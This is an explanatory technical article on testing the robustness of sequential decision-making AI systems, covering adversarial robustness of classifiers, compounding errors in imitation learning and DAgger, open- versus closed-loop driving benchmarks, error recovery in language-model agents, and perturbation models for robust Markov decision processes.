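# Testing the robustness of AI systems that make sequences of decisions

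## How a robustness test for a classifier works, and what it assumes

A machine learning system is robust if it keeps giving acceptable results when its inputs or working conditions differ from the ones its makers prepared it for. Researchers developed much of the testing method on classifiers, which take one input, such as a photograph, and return one label, such as "dog". Many other AI systems, such as self-driving cars, warehouse robots and language models that book travel, make long sequences of decisions, and each decision can change the situation in which the system makes the next one. The classifier test can't be applied to these systems unchanged because of what it measures and what it assumes.

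### The standard test

The tester starts with a fixed set of inputs that people have already labeled correctly. A common choice is CIFAR-10, whose test set holds 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. The classifier's clean accuracy is the share of these inputs it labels correctly. To test robustness, the tester lets an adversary alter every photograph slightly.

"Slightly" usually means that the changed image stays within a ball around the original, which contains all the images within some distance ε (epsilon) of it. On CIFAR-10, each colour value of each pixel can usually move by at most 8/255 of its range, or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. According to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers built to resist such changes, researchers choose ε small enough that the true label stays the same. For example, a picture of a dog still shows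 a dog after the change.

An input passes only if the classifier gives the right label to every image in its ball. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that pass:

$$RA(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(\tilde{x})=y_i\ \text{ for all } \tilde{x} \text{ with } \|\tilde{x}-x_i\|\le\varepsilon\big]$$

Here f is the classifier, n is the number of inputs, x_i is an input and y_i is its true label. The symbol 𝟙 equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Suppose a classifier labels nine out of ten unaltered photographs correctly, but for two of those nine, some permitted change makes it answer wrongly. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 70%.

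Nobody can check every image in a ball, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that computing the exact figure is in general NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in all cases. Testers therefore run attacks, which search for a permitted change that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a package of four attacks, and run each one only on the inputs for which the earlier ones failed. An input counts as robust if all four fail, though a better attack might have succeeded. The published number is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes. Methods that prove robustness mathematically give lower bounds, which are often well below the true value.

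Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly. In 2017 Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported 46% against the strongest attacks they tried. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 CIFAR-10 models under the 8/255 rule. The most robust of them has an accuracy of 93.6% on unaltered photographs, about six points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier. Its robust accuracy is 75.28%, which means it misclassifies roughly one photograph in four, either as it stands or after a change within the rule.

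### Three assumptions

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of robust training as a formula, and its shape shows what the test assumes. They look for the parameters θ that make this quantity small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

D is the source of labelled inputs, S is the set of permitted changes δ, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The maximum inside the brackets means that the adversary picks the permitted change that makes the loss on a single input largest. The average outside the brackets is taken over inputs drawn at random from D, and the adversary's changes don't affect which input is drawn next.

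This test assumes, first, that the classifier's answer to one input does not affect the next input. The list of photographs is fixed before the test starts, so a tester could shuffle it or split it among a hundred computers, and a deterministic classifier would get the same score under the same attacks.

The test also assumes that the adversary's choice on one input does not depend on earlier answers. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) shows why this assumption matters with an attack that alters no images. The attacker sends ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong, then sends that image every time. If the classifier errs on 2% of ordinary images, the first mistake takes 1/0.02 = 50 attempts on average. An attacker with 10,000 attempts can use the other 9,950 to repeat the known mistake, for an error rate of about 99.5%. Training against small perturbations does not help,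 because it generally leaves the error rate on ordinary images unchanged or raises it. To keep the error rate under this attack to 5%, the classifier would have to err on only about one ordinary image in 10,000.

Whether that matters depends on where the classifier is used. In one of Goodfellow's examples, a face-recognition system guards a door, and an intruder risks arrest each time they try a new pair of trick glasses. The ordinary test may be a fair guide in this case, unless the intruder can buy a copy of the system and practise at home. In another example, a detector screens uploads for fake images. An attacker can submit fakes from anonymous accounts until one gets through, then spread that one widely.

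Finally, the test assumes that the model and its users stay the same during and after testing. Developers normally freeze a classifier's parameters before putting it to use, and RobustBench admits only models that always give the same answer to the same input. Ordinary accuracy tests similarly assume that the data met in operation follow the same distribution as the data collected during design, which *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) calls a stationarity assumption. Changes in users get less attention. *Position* (2025), a paper on human factors in decisions that people and AI make together, observes that users revise their reliance on a system, meaning how far they act on its output without checking it, after each success or failure. A doctor who has seen the system get several patients right may check the next answer less carefully. The same wrong label would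 then do more harm in the tenth case than in the first, but robust accuracy counts both errors equally.

### Decisions in sequence

Imagine a hospital robot that carries medicines along a corridor from the pharmacy to a ward. It makes 100 decisions on the way, each time choosing to go straight, bear left, bear right or stop. The corridor passes an open flight of stairs. A human supervisor watches on a screen and can take over the controls.

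The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a survey of methods by which systems learn from the results of their own actions, build it from these parts:

- The state s_t is everything about the situation at decision t that affects what happens next: the robot's position and speed, the people in the corridor, the wetness of the floor.
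- The action a_t is what the robot does.
- The transition probabilities p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and action. On a wet floor "bear left" may end in a skid.
- The reward r_t is a number that scores the step.
- The policy π(a_t | s_t) is the rule by which the robot chooses, written as the probability of each action in each state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. As Gazi and colleagues remark, one can always satisfy this condition by counting the whole history as part of the state, although that state may be too large to work with.

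One complete trip is an episode, and the number of decisions in it, here 100, is the horizon H. The record of states and actions is the trajectory, τ. Its probability is a product over the steps:

$$P(\tau)=p_0(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The term p_0(s_1) is the chance of the starting state. Each later step contributes two factors to the product, the chance that the policy picks the action and the chance that the next state follows from it. Each step starts from the state the previous step produced, so a different action early in the trip can change every later factor, and errors can accumulate this way.

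The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The expected return averages that sum over all trajectories, each weighted by its probability:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big]$$

In this example, the robot earns one point for every decision that takes it safely onward and loses 100 points for a fall, after which it earns nothing more. A clean trip returns 100. A trip with a fall on the stairs at the sixtieth decision returns 59 − 100 = −41. If one trip in a hundred ends in such a fall and the rest are clean, the expected return is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−41) = 98.59, which is so close to the return for a clean trip that it hardly reflects the falls.

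So far the policy has chosen actions based on the state, but a real robot receives only an observation, such as a camera image, a distance reading or a count of wheel turns. The puddle round the corner and the supervisor's attention, which affects what happens in an emergency, are both part of the state but missing from the observation. This kind of task is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual remedy, in which the system keeps an internal summary of what it has observed, updates it with each new observation and lets the policy act on it.

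An observation can also be false. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (Radanović, Singla and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on attacks against such systems, gives manipulating observations as its example of an attack on a trained policy. Tampering with the robot's camera feed changes the observation but not the stairs, while spilling water in the corridor changes the state itself. A test has to specify which of these it permits.

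### Classification as the case where actions change nothing

A classifier fits the same description. The state is a photograph together with its true label, the observation is the photograph alone, the action is the label that the classifier returns, and the reward is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. What sets classification apart is the transition:

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=p_0(s_{t+1})$$

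The right-hand side contains neither the action nor the previous state, so the next photograph comes from the same source however the classifier labelled the last one. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that brings several kinds of decision problem under one definition, characterises classification by this property. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an everyday example, in which treating one patient does not alter the condition of the next.

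Put this transition into the product for P(τ), and the steps come apart. Each now has its own separate factor, and the expected return is simply H times the accuracy. Something similar happens with an adversary. Suppose it may change each photograph x_t by some δ_t within that photograph's own ball, and wants to make the total reward as low as possible. For a deterministic classifier,

$$\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\min_{\delta_t} r_t$$

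because δ_t affects r_t and no other reward. Averaged over photographs and divided by H, the right-hand side is the robust accuracy. This is the justification for testing one input at a time: an adversary that plans across a hundred photographs does no better than one that attacks each photograph separately. The result needs its conditions, though. Chance has to pick the photographs, and the adversary has to know the classifier fully beforehand, so that earlier answers teach it nothing. Goodfellow's attacker gains by repetition because he picks the photographs himself and learns from the answers.

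The equation does not hold in general for the robot. A change to the first observation can alter the first action, which alters the second state. The most damaging first change may do no immediate harm but steer the robot towards the stairs.

Whether a program's outputs affect its later inputs depends on how it is used. Cano Córdoba mentions research on classifiers whose decisions to accept or reject people change the data that arrive later. In such cases the transition depends on the action, and a test on a fixed list of past applicants leaves out that effect.

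None of the three assumptions holds for the delivery robot. Each steering decision changes the robot's position and therefore what its camera records next. Someone who wants the robot to fall can watch how it reacts to one obstacle, then place the next one when it nears the stairs. In the months after the test, its wheels wear, engineers update its software, and its supervisor starts to look away from the screen after several hundred uneventful trips.

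## How one error changes the situations that follow

Suppose the hospital robot learned to steer by imitation. A technician drove it from the pharmacy to the ward many times, and a learning program trained a policy to predict the technician's next action from each camera image. On recorded trips held out from training, the policy picks the technician's action 99% of the time. That is a good score on a classifier test, but every image in the test comes from a trip the technician drove. When the robot drives itself, its own actions affect which images the camera records next.

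### The states that a policy brings about

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, capture this with a distribution of states that depends on the policy. Write d_π^t(s) for the chance that the situation at decision t is s, if policy π made all the decisions before it. The first state comes from the starting distribution p_0, and each later distribution follows from the one before:

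$$d_\pi^{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s}\sum_{a} d_\pi^{t}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

Averaging the distribution of states at each decision over an episode gives d_π, the distribution of states that the policy brings about. The technician keeps to the middle of the corridor, so nearly all the recorded images show the corridor from there. A robot that has drifted towards the wall sees the corridor from an angle that rarely appears in the training data, so the 99% score can't be used to predict what it will do there.

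The mix of situations can also change because the outside world does. If the hospital lays a shinier floor or moves the pharmacy, p or p_0 changes, and even a perfect copy of the technician meets new states. When the system's own errors cause the change, the corridor stays the same and only π differs from the technician's policy. The distinction matters to a tester because new recordings of the technician would show the shiny floor but not the view from beside the wall.

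Self-caused shift also differs from the accumulation of independent errors. If errors are independent, a system with 99% accuracy per decision has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of making 100 decisions without an error. The same is true of a classifier labeling 100 photographs, although none of its labels affects the next photograph. This calculation shows how likely an error is but not how many decisions it affects, which for the classifier is always only one.

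### The same error rate, with and without recovery

How much an error lowers the robot's score depends on what happens next. If we ignore the stairs for now, a step counts as lost when the robot is off course and earns no point for it. On each step that it begins on course, the robot errs with probability 0.01.

If the robot corrects each error by the next step, it loses one step per error. The expected loss over 100 steps is then 100 × 0.01 = 1 step.

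If it never corrects an error, step t is lost whenever an error has occurred at any step up to t, which has probability 1 − 0.99^t. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of lost steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)=100-99\left(1-0.99^{100}\right)\approx 37.2$$

The expected loss is close to the 37% above only because the example uses 100 steps, over which the robot makes one error on average. Over 200 steps, the chance of a perfect run is 13% and the expected loss is 114 steps.

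A third robot might have one chance in ten of getting back on course at each step. Its losses lie in between:

| Recovery after an error | Steps lost in 10 | Steps lost in 100 | Steps lost in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the next step | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| One chance in ten at each step | 0.4 | 8.4 | 17.4 |
| Never | 0.5 | 37.2 | 114.3 |

All three robots can score 99% on the technician's recordings, because the recordings contain only on-course states. The robots differ in what they do off course.

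### The quadratic bound, and how DAgger reduces it

Without recovery, doubling a short trip roughly quadruples the loss, from 0.53 steps in 10 to 1.97 in 20. Ross and Bagnell proved that, under certain conditions, growth with the square of the horizon is the worst that can happen. Their result, as Ross and colleagues restate it, reads as follows when written for rewards:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le H^2\varepsilon$$

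Here π* is the expert's policy, π is the learned copy, J is the expected return, and ε is the copy's error rate on the states the expert visits, averaged over the H steps.

The square is easy to explain when the expert always acts the same way in the same state. The copy scores the same as the expert until it first chooses a different action. The chance of this happening within H steps is at most Hε, and the copy can then lose at most one point per step, or H points in all. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of at most H²ε.

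The argument requires each step's reward to lie between 0 and 1, so the 100-point penalty for a fall on the stairs would need rescaling. It also counts every departure from the expert as a mistake, even a harmless one. Most importantly, it assumes nothing about the copy's behaviour in states that the expert never visits, so the bound must cover the worst case. For the delivery robot, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 lost steps, which is uninformative because the entire trip is 100 steps long.

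The bound is still tight, meaning that the loss does grow this way in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time and errs with probability ε when given the correct previous item. At ε = 1%, the expected number of mistakes in 100 steps is 1 if the program is always given the correct previous item. If it has to use its own previous prediction instead, their formula gives about 29.

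Ross and colleagues also prove a second bound, which brings in recovery. Suppose the copy takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over. Let u be the most that this single action can cost over the rest of the episode. If ε now stands for the copy's error rate on the states that the copy itself reaches, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le uH\varepsilon$$

If the expert can correct any mistake immediately, u is about 1 and the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon, H. But u can be as large as H when nobody can undo a mistake, and the loss can then again grow with the square of the horizon.

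To use this second bound, a developer needs a policy with few errors on its own states. Ross and colleagues propose a training method for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. For the robot it would work like this:

1. The technician drives, and the program trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The policy drives. For every state it reaches, the technician notes what he would have done there.
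3. The program adds these labelled states to the old ones and trains a new policy on everything collected so far.
4. The policy and the technician repeat the second and third steps many times, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If the first policy tends to drift towards the wall, the second round of data contains views from beside the wall and the action that leads away from it. In early rounds the technician can make some of the decisions himself, so that a poor policy doesn't end up in places a better one would never reach.

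With enough data in each round, and under technical conditions on the loss, DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH to produce at least one policy that loses at most uHε_N plus a constant. Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. If no available policy can imitate the technician well in those states, ε_N stays large and the bound is weak. DAgger doesn't reduce u either, so a fall down the stairs is as harmful as before. Training also requires letting an unfinished policy drive, which may be acceptable in a racing game (one of the tasks on which Ross and colleagues tested DAgger) but not beside an open stairwell.

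### Later results that qualify the bound

For years researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that plain imitation from recordings, known as behaviour cloning, was bound to do badly on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is too pessimistic. In the argument above, H²ε is the product of the possible loss, H, and the chance of any departure from the expert, Hε. They show that the chance of a departure need not grow with the horizon if the program trains with the logarithmic loss, which grows without limit as the policy gives the expert's action a probability closer to zero. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

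$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where n is the number of demonstrated episodes, R is the largest possible return and |Π| is the number of policies the program can choose from. The horizon enters only through R. If each step can earn up to one point, R equals H and the loss grows linearly.

This result holds only if the expert's own policy is among the candidates and the learned policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most modern ones do. If it uses separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth returns, and DAgger can still help. The number of demonstrations needed can also grow with the square of the horizon if the expert varies his actions at random. Foster and colleagues tested the favourable case on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, scaling rewards so that different horizons were comparable. The learned policies did no worse on longer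 episodes.

Foster and colleagues bound the loss in terms of the number of demonstrations, given their conditions on training. A tester who knows only that a system scores 99% on the expert's states can't apply that result, so the quadratic bound remains the best available.

Both bounds also assume that a copy can match the expert's action exactly. This is possible when the choice is between left, right, straight and stop, but a steering angle can take any value, so a copy will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push dies away by itself.

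The argument uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. In each one, the expert makes small corrections that keep the system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of the two systems, and its small errors there will compound.

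This is again a worst case, and it did not occur with Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues list ways to limit the growth of errors. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of states are sufficient. More complicated policies can also help, such as those that commit to several actions at a time ("action chunking") or that draw their actions from a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators. In a simulation of a system built to be difficult, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors, the diffusion policy did better, and action chunking improved it further. All of them did worse than applying no control at all, because the system was stable when left alone. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines chunking and wider data. But Simchowitz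 and colleagues prove that if the system itself is unstable, no method that only watches the expert can avoid exponential growth in every case.

### Driving programs that took both kinds of test

The practical effect is easiest to see in automated driving, where developers have run both open-loop and closed-loop tests on the same programs. An open-loop test gives the planner (the part of the system that chooses the car's path) recorded traffic situations and compares its choices with what the human driver did. A closed-loop test lets the planner drive in a simulator. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that the open-loop test scores a planner on the expert's distribution of states, while the closed-loop test scores it on its own distribution.

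The nuPlan challenge included both open-loop and closed-loop tests. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), most of the submitted planners scored well in the open-loop part, but scores fell significantly in the closed-loop parts. The rankings changed too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that the planner ranked first in the open-loop part of the 2023 challenge did poorly in closed loop. They also cite a result by Li and colleagues, in which a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, and nothing about the road, matched the best open-loop scores on a widely used dataset.

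Wang and colleagues then collected published results for planners that had been tested in both ways. For seven of them, they compared the average distance between the planned and human paths with the driving score in the CARLA simulator. UniAD had the smallest average distance, 0.73, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had an average distance of 0.92 and the highest driving score, 65.89. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and driving score, although the seven pairs they print give about −0.14. A correlation of −1 would mean that smaller distances always went with better driving, and 0 would mean no relation. Seven planners are too few to distinguish either figure from zero.

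NAVSIM, an open-loop test built on recorded traffic, scores a planner's proposed four seconds of driving by checking whether the car would hit anything, leave the road or fail to make progress. *NAVSIM* (2024) found that this score tracks closed-loop results more closely than distance to the human path does. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's combined score and the closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. However, only eight planners had both scores, and most of the driving scores come from single runs, which can differ by about five points for the same planner.

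Some planners still ranked differently on the two tests. SafeDrive, which scored best of the eight at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues suggest its caution as a possible reason. A car that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses little, but over a whole route it can miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time. This would be a good example of self-caused shift, but it is doubtful because, by their own description, the scoring rules used for this comparison leave low-speed penalties out of the driving score and relax the time limit.

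A closed-loop simulator can also include other drivers' reactions to the planner. In NAVSIM, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. A planner that cuts in sharply may therefore go unpenalized, whereas a simulated driver in Bench2Drive might brake or swerve in response. The nuPlan challenge separated the effect of these reactions from the effect of the planner's own states by running closed-loop tests both with and without reactive traffic.

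### Language models on long tasks

An error by a language-model agent can change both the computer it works on and its context, the text that the model receives as input at the next step. If the agent deletes the wrong file, the file is gone from the computer, and a record of the deletion stays in the context. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentRewind* that early errors can spread through both. Their recovery system saves matching copies of the computer's state and the context, so that an agent can go back to an earlier point and try again. In their experiments, agents succeeded more often with this system than with the other methods they tested.

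Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the effect of the context with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to English words. In each turn, it gets one word and must look up its number and add it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

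If accuracy per turn stayed at a constant p and no error could be undone, the chance of a perfect run would drop to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) turns. This gives 69 turns at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy would allow a much longer run. But accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even for the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a perfect run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

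To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct record, the largest models they tried were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, although the task at turn 100 was no harder. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it affected larger models too. They suggest it may happen because a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and another mistake is more likely after a text full of mistakes.

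Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer ("thinking" models) did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Removing old turns from the context helped the other models, but that works only in tasks where the model needs nothing except the last total. Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, partly because they made new errors while checking.

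The first experiment tested addition, which is very different from a task like booking travel. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and estimated that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates depend on their own interpretation of other people's annotations and lack the controlled comparison that makes the first experiment convincing.

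Tests from 2026 suggest that reasoning has not removed the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance fell by 10–20%, and the new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Telling the models that the earlier attempt was wrong did not fully remove the effect. The two findings may well be compatible, because a thinking model can work out each turn of the adding task afresh, while a failed attempt at the problem it has to solve is harder to ignore.

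*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models rarely corrected a false claim in their own earlier reasoning, but did so much more often when the same words appeared in a user's message or a tool's output. A tester who measures recovery by planting an error in a user's message will therefore tend to overestimate how well the agent recovers from its own mistakes.

Studies of complete agent runs give very different recovery rates. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on tasks that require many calls to external tools. On one of the two benchmarks, 96% of its runs contained at least one error. The model later corrected about 19% of its erroneous steps, as judged by another model. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors within the same run and found that agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors. The rate was 76.0% when both errors were of the same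 type and 47.5% when they were of different types. The authors think that an agent can reuse a correction that worked before. This would be the reverse of self-conditioning, because a repaired mistake in the context would serve as a useful example. But some types of error may be easier to repair, which would also raise the rate for pairs of the same type.

Whether an agent gets any signal that it has gone wrong seems to matter a good deal. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors such as a rejected command, though often after much trial and error. They had more trouble when no error message prompted them, and tended to leave out small final steps they had read about much earlier. The number of steps by itself is a poor guide to difficulty. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that agents controlling a body can break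 down after a few actions, while web agents can remain reliable on tasks of similar length.

### What a test has to record

A closed-loop test needs a way to score single steps in states no expert visited. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, borrow one from DAgger. They tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options without writing text, in five simple games. At every step, a reference program worked out the right action for the state Jev had reached.

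In BabyAI-Text, where the player follows instructions in a small grid world, Jev chose the reference action on 52% of first steps. From the seventh step on, it did so 7% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the six actions at random. It kept trying to go forward, and after the first step 96% of those moves ran into a wall or an object and changed nothing. Jev completed 20.8% of the missions, while the reference program completed all of them. Testing only opening positions would have made Jev look mediocre and would not have revealed that it gets stuck repeating failed moves.

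Per-step accuracy on reached states can count good actions as wrong, because several actions may be equally good and the reference program names only one. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, Jev agreed with the reference on 17.9% of steps but completed 35.1% of the tasks. A tester therefore has to record episode success as well, and partial credit is not a substitute for it. In *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), which tests models that control a simulated robot, one trained version had a progress score of 78% on shorter tasks but a strict success rate of 14% on the same tasks.

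The third quantity is the recovery rate, the share of errors after which the system gets back on course within a stated number of steps. This rate distinguishes the robot that loses 1 step from the one that loses 37. The tester should separately count irreversible errors, since they make u large however skilled the policy is. Jev failed 15 cooking tasks in TextWorld, another of the games that Deußer and colleagues used. In 9 of them, it had cooked an ingredient the wrong way, and no later action could save the meal.

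A good policy makes few errors, so ordinary episodes offer few chances to see it recover, and very rare failures need separate search methods to find them. *Replan for Error Recovery* starts a third of its 1,503 test episodes after something has already gone wrong, such as an object being hidden or missing. The tester of the hospital robot could similarly start some trips with the robot at an angle to the wall or a metre from the stairs. The result then depends partly on the choice of starting states, and an adversary who times the disturbance would produce worse ones than random timing would.

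## What may be disturbed, and how the choice changes the verdict

A tester who starts the hospital robot at an angle to the wall has chosen one of many possible disturbances. The camera could also give a false position, a motor could respond weakly, or the floor could be wet. A policy that works under one of these disturbances may fail under another, so calling it robust means little until the tester has stated which disturbances the claim covers.

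This statement is the perturbation model. It specifies what a disturbance may affect, how large it may be, how often it may occur, and what an adversary knows when choosing it. Let M be the set of disturbances that the model permits, and let J(π; m) be the expected return of policy π under disturbance m. The robustness of π under M is its lowest expected return:

$$J_M(\pi)=\min_{m\in M} J(\pi;m)$$

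If the disturbances come from chance rather than an adversary, the tester can average the return over them instead of taking the minimum. The average and the minimum can differ a lot even when the disturbances have the same maximum size. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares random and adversarial disturbances on a simulated four-legged robot. False observations chosen by a language model lowered the return more than random noise from the same range, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500. The harm can also depend on which steps are attacked. Radanović and colleagues describe an experiment on the video game Pong in which attacking 15% of the steps, chosen for their importance, brought the score as low as attacking every step.

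### Four places where a disturbance can enter

While a policy is operating, a disturbance can enter through the observation, the action, the transition or the starting state.

To keep the formulas short, suppose that the robot normally observes the whole state. A disturbed observation s̃_t then takes the place of the state as the policy's input:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s}_t),\qquad \tilde{s}_t=s_t+\delta_t,\qquad \|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon$$

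If a knock turns the camera slightly, the robot may appear to be 10 cm to the left of where it really is. It then steers to correct an error that doesn't exist.

For actions, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two kinds of disturbance. In one, another action replaces the chosen one with probability α, as when someone bumps into the robot. In the other, the disturbance mixes with the chosen action at every step, like a constant force:

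$$\tilde{\pi}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar{\pi}(a\mid s)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \tilde{a}_t=(1-\alpha)\,a_t+\alpha\,\bar{a}_t$$

Here π̄ is the adversary's policy and ā_t is its action. With α = 0.1, if the agent commands 10 degrees left and the adversary commands 30 degrees right, the wheels turn 6 degrees left.

A disturbed transition leaves the observation and the action alone but changes what follows from them. The tester chooses a measure of distance D between probability distributions and permits every p̃ within a radius ρ of the usual transition probabilities:

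$$D\big(\tilde{p}(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\rho$$

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) builds one such set for each pair of state and action. A wet patch might raise the chance of a skid after "bear left" from 0.01 to 0.1. If D is the largest change in any single probability, a set with radius 0.09 includes this change. The probabilities may also shift slowly over months of use.

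Finally, the episode can begin somewhere unusual. The disturbed starting distribution satisfies D(p̃_0, p_0) ≤ ρ_0, or the tester simply lists the permitted starting states. In one of Gu and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm has to open a door, and the door's initial distance from the robot varies together with the height of its handle. Starting states are the easiest of the four to test, because the expected return is an average over them:

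$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s} p_0(s)\,V^{\pi}(s)$$

V^π(s) is the expected return when the robot starts in state s and follows policy π. If the robot may start in any state on a list, the worst case is the listed state with the lowest V^π(s).

A physical fault can often fit into more than one of these places. Tessler and colleagues point out that extra weight on a robot, which changes the transitions, can also count as a force opposing its actions. They prove that their first kind of action disturbance is a special case of uncertain transitions.

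Tampering with the data or rewards during training would change the policy itself. Radanović and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. Here the policy is already fixed when the disturbance begins.

Published tests cover these places unevenly. *RobustVLA* (2025) tests robot policies that take images and instructions as input, using five image disturbances and three levels of action noise. A good score on that test is not evidence that a policy can handle an unusually slippery object. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores each training method under disturbed actions, observations and environments, at five strengths each. *Fuz-RL* (2026) also applies all three at once, because their effects do not just add up. A robot might stay upright with a false position report or a wet floor alone, but fall when it faces both.

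### A false report and a changed world

Disturbed observations and disturbed transitions have separate mathematical descriptions. Both descriptions usually replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, and multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process. For each true state s there is a set B(s) of states that the adversary may report instead. The value of a fixed policy under the worst permitted reports satisfies

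$$\tilde{V}(s)=\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat{s})\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde{V}(s')\big]$$

The false report ŝ affects only which action the policy chooses, and the true state s determines what that action does. If the robot is 30 cm from the stairs and the adversary reports 60 cm, the robot acts as though it had 60 cm. In an ordinary partially observable process, sensor errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas here the adversary picks the most harmful error.

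In the robust Markov decision process, the policy sees the true state but the transition probabilities are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues credit this description to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published it in the mid-2000s. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to 1973. Let 𝒫 be the set of all transition rules P that the tester considers possible. The robust Bellman equation defines the best value that a policy can guarantee:

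$$V^*(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big]$$

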